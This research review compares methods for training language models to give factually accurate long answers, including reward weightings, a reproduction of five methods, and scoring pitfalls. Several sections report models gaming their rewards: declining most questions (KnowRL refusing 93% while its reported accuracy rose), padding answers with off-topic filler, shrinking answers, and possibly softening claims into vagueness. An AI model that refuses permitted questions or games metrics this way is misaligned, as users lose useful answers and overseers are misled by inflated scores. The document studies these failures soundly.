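| Prompts | Version | Claims per answer | Share true | True claims | False claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | Untrained | 16.6 | 28.7% | 4.8 | 11.8 |
| Biographies | Trained | 8.0 | 75.7% | 6.1 | 1.9 |
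| LongFact | Untrained | 22.6 | 89.9% | 20.3 | 2.3 |
| LongFact | Trained | 14.7 | 97.3% | 14.3 | 0.4 |

This training clearly improved biographies, which had more true claims and far fewer false ones. On LongFact, where the untrained model was already accurate, each answer lost about six true claims along with about two false ones. That is worthwhile only if a false claim does more than about three times as much harm as a true one does good. A version that ignored the reasoning shortened biographies further, to 5.2 claims, of which only 2.7 were true.

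Refusals also increased. The trained versions of Qwen3-4B declined about 30% of biography requests, and an answer without claims counts as fully correct. The share of biographies without an error rose from 5% to 44%, but refusals probably account for most of that 44%.

Caution was also easier to learn than accuracy. On short trivia questions, another model's wrong answers fell steeply in the first 40 steps of training, while its share of correct answers rose only slightly. Most of the gain in accuracy came later. A developer who stops training early may therefore get a model that mainly declines to answer. Wang and colleagues tried three ways to stop long answers from shrinking, but each had drawbacks.

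### Rewarding what the model already knows

A reward can counter brevity by specifying the facts an answer should contain. In *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) draw these facts from the model's own knowledge. In their method, KLCF, they ask the model each question eight times before training, extract the claims from its answers and check them against Wikipedia. The important claims that Wikipedia supports become a checklist of about 11 facts per question for a model with 14 billion parameters.

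The checked claims are also used to train a second model to estimate whether a claim is true without searching for evidence. The main training then rewards the original model for covering the checklist, not contradicting it, and making claims that the second model rates as likely to be true. Smaller terms in the reward encourage general quality and discourage excessive length.

Li and colleagues varied the weights of these terms for Qwen2.5-14B. The table shows coverage and precision on LongWiki, a set of questions based on Wikipedia articles, and win rate on LongFact, with GPT-4.1 as the judge. Coverage reaches its maximum at 32 supported claims.

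| Reward | FActScore | Coverage | Precision | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 46.8% | 0.661 | 0.435 | – |
| Checklist only | 48.8% | 0.678 | 0.424 | 95.0% |
| Checklist and truth | 61.2% | 0.681 | 0.552 | 94.6% |
| Truth only | 69.6% | 0.369 | 0.724 | 36.8% |

Rewarding truth alone gave the best precision but cut coverage by almost half, while rewarding the checklist alone kept coverage high but did little for accuracy. Combining the two rewards improved both accuracy and coverage. The checklist version had a win rate of 95.0%, even though its precision on LongFact had fallen slightly, from 0.685 to 0.672. The judge's verdicts evidently depended much more on how comprehensive the answers were than on their errors, so a high win rate from such a judge may not mean that answers have become more accurate.

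Li and colleagues compared three rewards for training a model that had already learned to write out its reasoning. On LongWiki, the model's combined score for precision and coverage was 0.510 with FActScore alone, 0.610 with FActScore plus a bonus for the number of claims, and 0.651 with KLCF. FActScore with the bonus is a much simpler reward than KLCF, yet it provided most of the improvement over FActScore alone. KLCF's main practical advantage may be speed, since computing its reward took 127 seconds per training step, compared with 1,056 for FActScore.

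The checklist can only include facts from the untrained model's eight answers. If those answers all omit the chemist's main discovery, KLCF won't reward the model for adding it. Li and colleagues accept this because they want training to bring out facts the model already contains rather than teach it new ones.

RioRAG instead takes its checklist from web pages that the model can read while it answers (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2026, *Reinforced Informativeness Optimization for Long-Form Retrieval-Augmented Generation*). The reward is the share of the checklist that the answer covers. Once the answer exceeds a set length, the reward falls faster the longer the answer gets, which discourages padding even if the extra text is true.

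On LongFact, the trained model covered 72.8% of the facts, compared with 62.8% after DPO and 49.6% for a model that was only given the pages. On RAGChecker, a second test, its hallucination rate was 20.9%, compared with 27.8% after DPO. The reward subtracts nothing for false claims, but errors still fell, probably because the easiest way to cover the checklist was to use the pages it came from. A model that answers from memory has no such source, so the same reward might encourage it to guess.

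### Leaving out what the model doubts

*Only Say What You Know* (May 2026) describes calibration-aware generation, a training method that doesn't use a reward. Models learn to label each step of their reasoning as reliable or unreliable and to rely only on the reliable steps when they answer. The training labels come from VeriScore. GPT-5 writes the target answers by revising the model's original ones, with instructions to "downweight, soften, or omit" anything that depends on an unreliable step. Smaller models also go through a second stage, in which they learn from a larger model already trained this way.

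For Qwen3-14B, precision rose from 62.7% to 72.5% and coverage fell only from 79.9% to 78.8%, while the answers became 61% shorter. Some of the deleted text must have been false or repetitive. But an answer with well over K true claims can lose many of them without losing any coverage. Coverage also fell for the other two Qwen models after the first stage, but it rose for both Llama models.

The best results came from requiring support for about 40% to 50% of a step's claims before counting it as reliable. Stricter requirements raised precision but removed too much useful information.

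The same experiments tested Chen and colleagues' reward on five models. Precision changed by at most about two points in either direction. For Llama-3.1-8B, it went from 62.9% to 63.0%, while coverage rose from 67.7% to 80.6%. The reward therefore had some effect, but it did not come close to reproducing the published gain in precision. This wasn't an exact replication, because the starting models and the scoring differed from those in the original experiments.

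### Five methods under the same conditions

Such comparisons are hard to interpret because each research group uses its own models, prompts and scores. In October 2026, Amatya and colleagues published an independent reproduction of five methods:

- FLAME trains on pairs of answers ranked by factual precision.
- FactAlign labels an answer as good if its F1@100 is above the model's own average, and also labels individual sentences.
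- KnowRL gives 2 points for a correct short answer, 1 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer, and also rewards correct formatting and accurate reasoning.
- FactGRPO is their name for Chen and colleagues' method.
- FAITH estimates whether the model knows the answer to a question, adds that estimate to the prompt and uses it in the reward.

They first repeated each method in its original setting, and none of the original results fully reproduced. FLAME improved biographies by 2.6 points, not the 5.6 in the original paper, and its answers were less helpful than that paper had reported. FactAlign's released model scored 2.7 points above its starting point, but the model they trained themselves scored 2.6 points below the starting point. They had trained it without some of the original data, and the original paper had also found a small drop without that data.

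KnowRL shows how a score can rise as a model becomes less useful. If a model has probability p of being right, answering earns an average reward of 3p − 1 and declining earns 1, so declining earns more whenever p is below two thirds. In all four training runs that skipped the preliminary training or used the released settings, the model ended up declining at least 97% of questions. In a run that followed the paper's instructions, it declined about 0.2%.

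The released KnowRL model also declined most questions. On 500 SimpleQA questions, it refused 93%, compared with 10% for the model it started from, and the number of correct answers fell from nine to two. Its reported accuracy still rose from 2.00% to 5.71%, roughly matching the published improvement, because that figure leaves out refusals.

Amatya and colleagues then trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with all five methods and tested the resulting models in the same way. The table shows their scores on 490 biographies, where 20 supported claims count as full coverage. The last column counts only claims that a judge model considered relevant.

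| Method | Claims | Supported | Precision | Coverage | Precision, relevant claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 27.6 | 12.0 | 0.351 | 0.472 | 0.283 |
| FLAME | 23.5 | 10.6 | 0.338 | 0.436 | 0.294 |
| FactAlign | 27.1 | 11.7 | 0.343 | 0.468 | 0.284 |
| KnowRL | 29.8 | 11.3 | 0.281 | 0.440 | 0.237 |
| FactGRPO | 25.4 | 10.1 | 0.342 | 0.466 | 0.301 |
| FAITH | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.374 | 0.019 | 0.372 |

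No method substantially improved on the untrained model on any of the four sets of prompts. FactGRPO had the highest F1@K on biographies, but its only significant gain was 0.017, after irrelevant claims were removed. It also lost about 18 points of accuracy on TruthfulQA, and FAITH lost about 25.

FAITH's first place for precision comes from answers about three words long. The untrained model's biographies averaged 274 words. Their length fell to three words during the first stage of training, when the model imitated short answers to trivia questions, and stayed there during reinforcement learning. So the reward didn't teach FAITH to be brief. The experiments by Wang and colleagues on Qwen3-4B and by Li and colleagues are better evidence that a reward can teach a model to be brief.

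### Filler in the reproduction

FactGRPO's reward rose with the number of filler claims in an answer. When one model trained with this method was asked about Diego Suarez, a garden designer, it answered that it had no information about him. It then explained that garden designers consider climate and soil, and named some famous designers. The precision term of the reward was 0.93. When asked about a humorist called Shaolin, the model described the Shaolin Temple in China, and the precision term was 0.84.

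Those answers came from a first training run that mistakenly omitted the relevance term. Amatya and colleagues repeated the training with the term included, but it made little difference. The term can add at most 0.1, and the judge preferred the trained model's answer only about a third of the time, so it added about 0.03 on average.

This proves that filler earns reward, but not that training produced more of it. Filler appeared in 36% of FactGRPO's biographies, the low end of the 36% to 46% range for methods that wrote long answers. In the first run, the average reward rose by only 0.014 over 400 steps, so the model had hardly learned to raise it, with filler or otherwise. Better evidence that training increases padding comes from Chen and colleagues' own experiment, in which precision and detail rose while the win rate fell.

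### What the reproduction can't rule out

The reproduction used one 8-billion-parameter base model and trained each method only once. In each method's main stage, it trained an adapter, a small set of added weights, instead of the whole model. FactGRPO's reinforcement learning lasted 400 steps, about a tenth of the original, so the result is weak evidence of what the full training would achieve.

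The short run doesn't explain everything, because the results differed before reinforcement learning began. Chen and colleagues reported that the first stage of training alone raised precision on biographies from 25.9% to 36.5%. In the reproduction, the corresponding stage barely changed precision, from 35.1% to 35.3%. Differences in how the two groups trained or scored the models might account for this. The untrained model scored about 9 points higher in the reproduction than in the original paper.

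### When scoring matters more than training

Amatya and colleagues found that several measurement choices changed the scores more than the training method did. One is K, which is set to the median number of claims and so depends on the models compared. In an earlier round of scoring, the untrained model's F1@K on biographies was 0.442 with K = 5 and 0.331 with K = 29. At K = 20, all the models that wrote long answers scored within 0.05 of each other.

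The lowest K came from a group that included five versions of FAITH. Their very short answers lowered the median, which raised their own scores. FAITH scored 0.164 with K = 5 but 0.049 with K = 20. Even FactGRPO's one significant gain disappeared when K rose from 20 to 23.

The rule for scoring answers without claims can matter even more. FAITH's precision on the fact-seeking instructions was 0.101 under one rule and 0.781 under another. Relevance filtering lowered precision by 4 to 15 points for the models that wrote long answers, and it also changed their ranking. On biographies, the untrained model had the highest precision of these models before filtering, but FactGRPO, FLAME and FactAlign all had higher precision afterward. Most of these differences were too small to be significant.

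The source of evidence had a larger effect. Checking the biographies against Wikipedia instead of the web lowered the untrained model's precision from 0.351 to 0.140. Wikipedia supported only about two fifths of the claims that the web supported. A reward based on Wikipedia would therefore penalize many true claims and teach a model to favor the facts that Wikipedia includes.

The same answer doesn't always receive the same score. When Amatya and colleagues ran the scorer twice on the same answers, it extracted identical lists of claims from fewer than half of them. During training, this noise can make one answer score higher than an equally good one. Averaging over many answers reduces random noise but doesn't correct a consistent preference for filler.

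### The thinner evidence on vagueness

Experiments have shown that factuality rewards can make answers shorter and less relevant. None of these studies measured whether training also made the remaining claims less specific, although most of the rewards would allow it. Like factual precision, the first two terms of Chen and colleagues' reward don't penalize a model for making its claims vaguer if the number of claims stays the same.

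The examples of the "more general" statements they found in answers show a change of subject rather than vagueness. Facts about immigration law can be specific and still tell the reader little about Leon Wildes. An answer that said only that Wildes was "a lawyer who worked in the United States" would be vague in the sense that matters here, but nobody counted such answers.

The evidence from KLCF is a single example, in which a model answers a question about the lawyer Amal Clooney before and after training. Li and colleagues say the untrained model's answer was partly vague and that training made it more specific as well as longer. The trained model corrected her birthday and the name of her Oxford college. But it also wrote that she "collaborates with international legal bodies" and often speaks at conferences and universities, which would be true of many prominent lawyers.

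Calibration-aware generation is the most likely of these methods to produce less specific claims, because GPT-5's instructions allow it to soften doubtful content as well as delete it. Readers can't tell from the published scores how often it softened content. If the model replaced a doubtful date with just the year, precision would rise and coverage would stay the same or rise, just as they would if it had learned the correct date.

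Vagueness might be less common than the formulas suggest, for two reasons. First, reinforcement learning can only strengthen behavior that a model already shows some of the time. A model asked for a biography often writes a short answer or drifts off the subject, but it may rarely write "in the first half of the twentieth century" where it could give a date. Second, VeriScore may discourage some vague claims, because it extracts only claims with enough detail to check, and a web search often fails to support very general ones. There is little evidence for either explanation, and a model that has learned to make its claims less specific, as Ellinger and Groh's models did, would produce vague claims more often, giving a reward more chances to strengthen them.

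Researchers could test this with models they have already trained. They would compare how specific a model's claims about the same fact are before and after training, using answer ladders or entity counts. They would also need to check whether the original details were correct. If training mostly changed wrong dates to correct years, the model would have learned to leave out details it was likely to get wrong. If training changed correct dates to years just as often, the model would have learned to be vague whether or not its details were correct.
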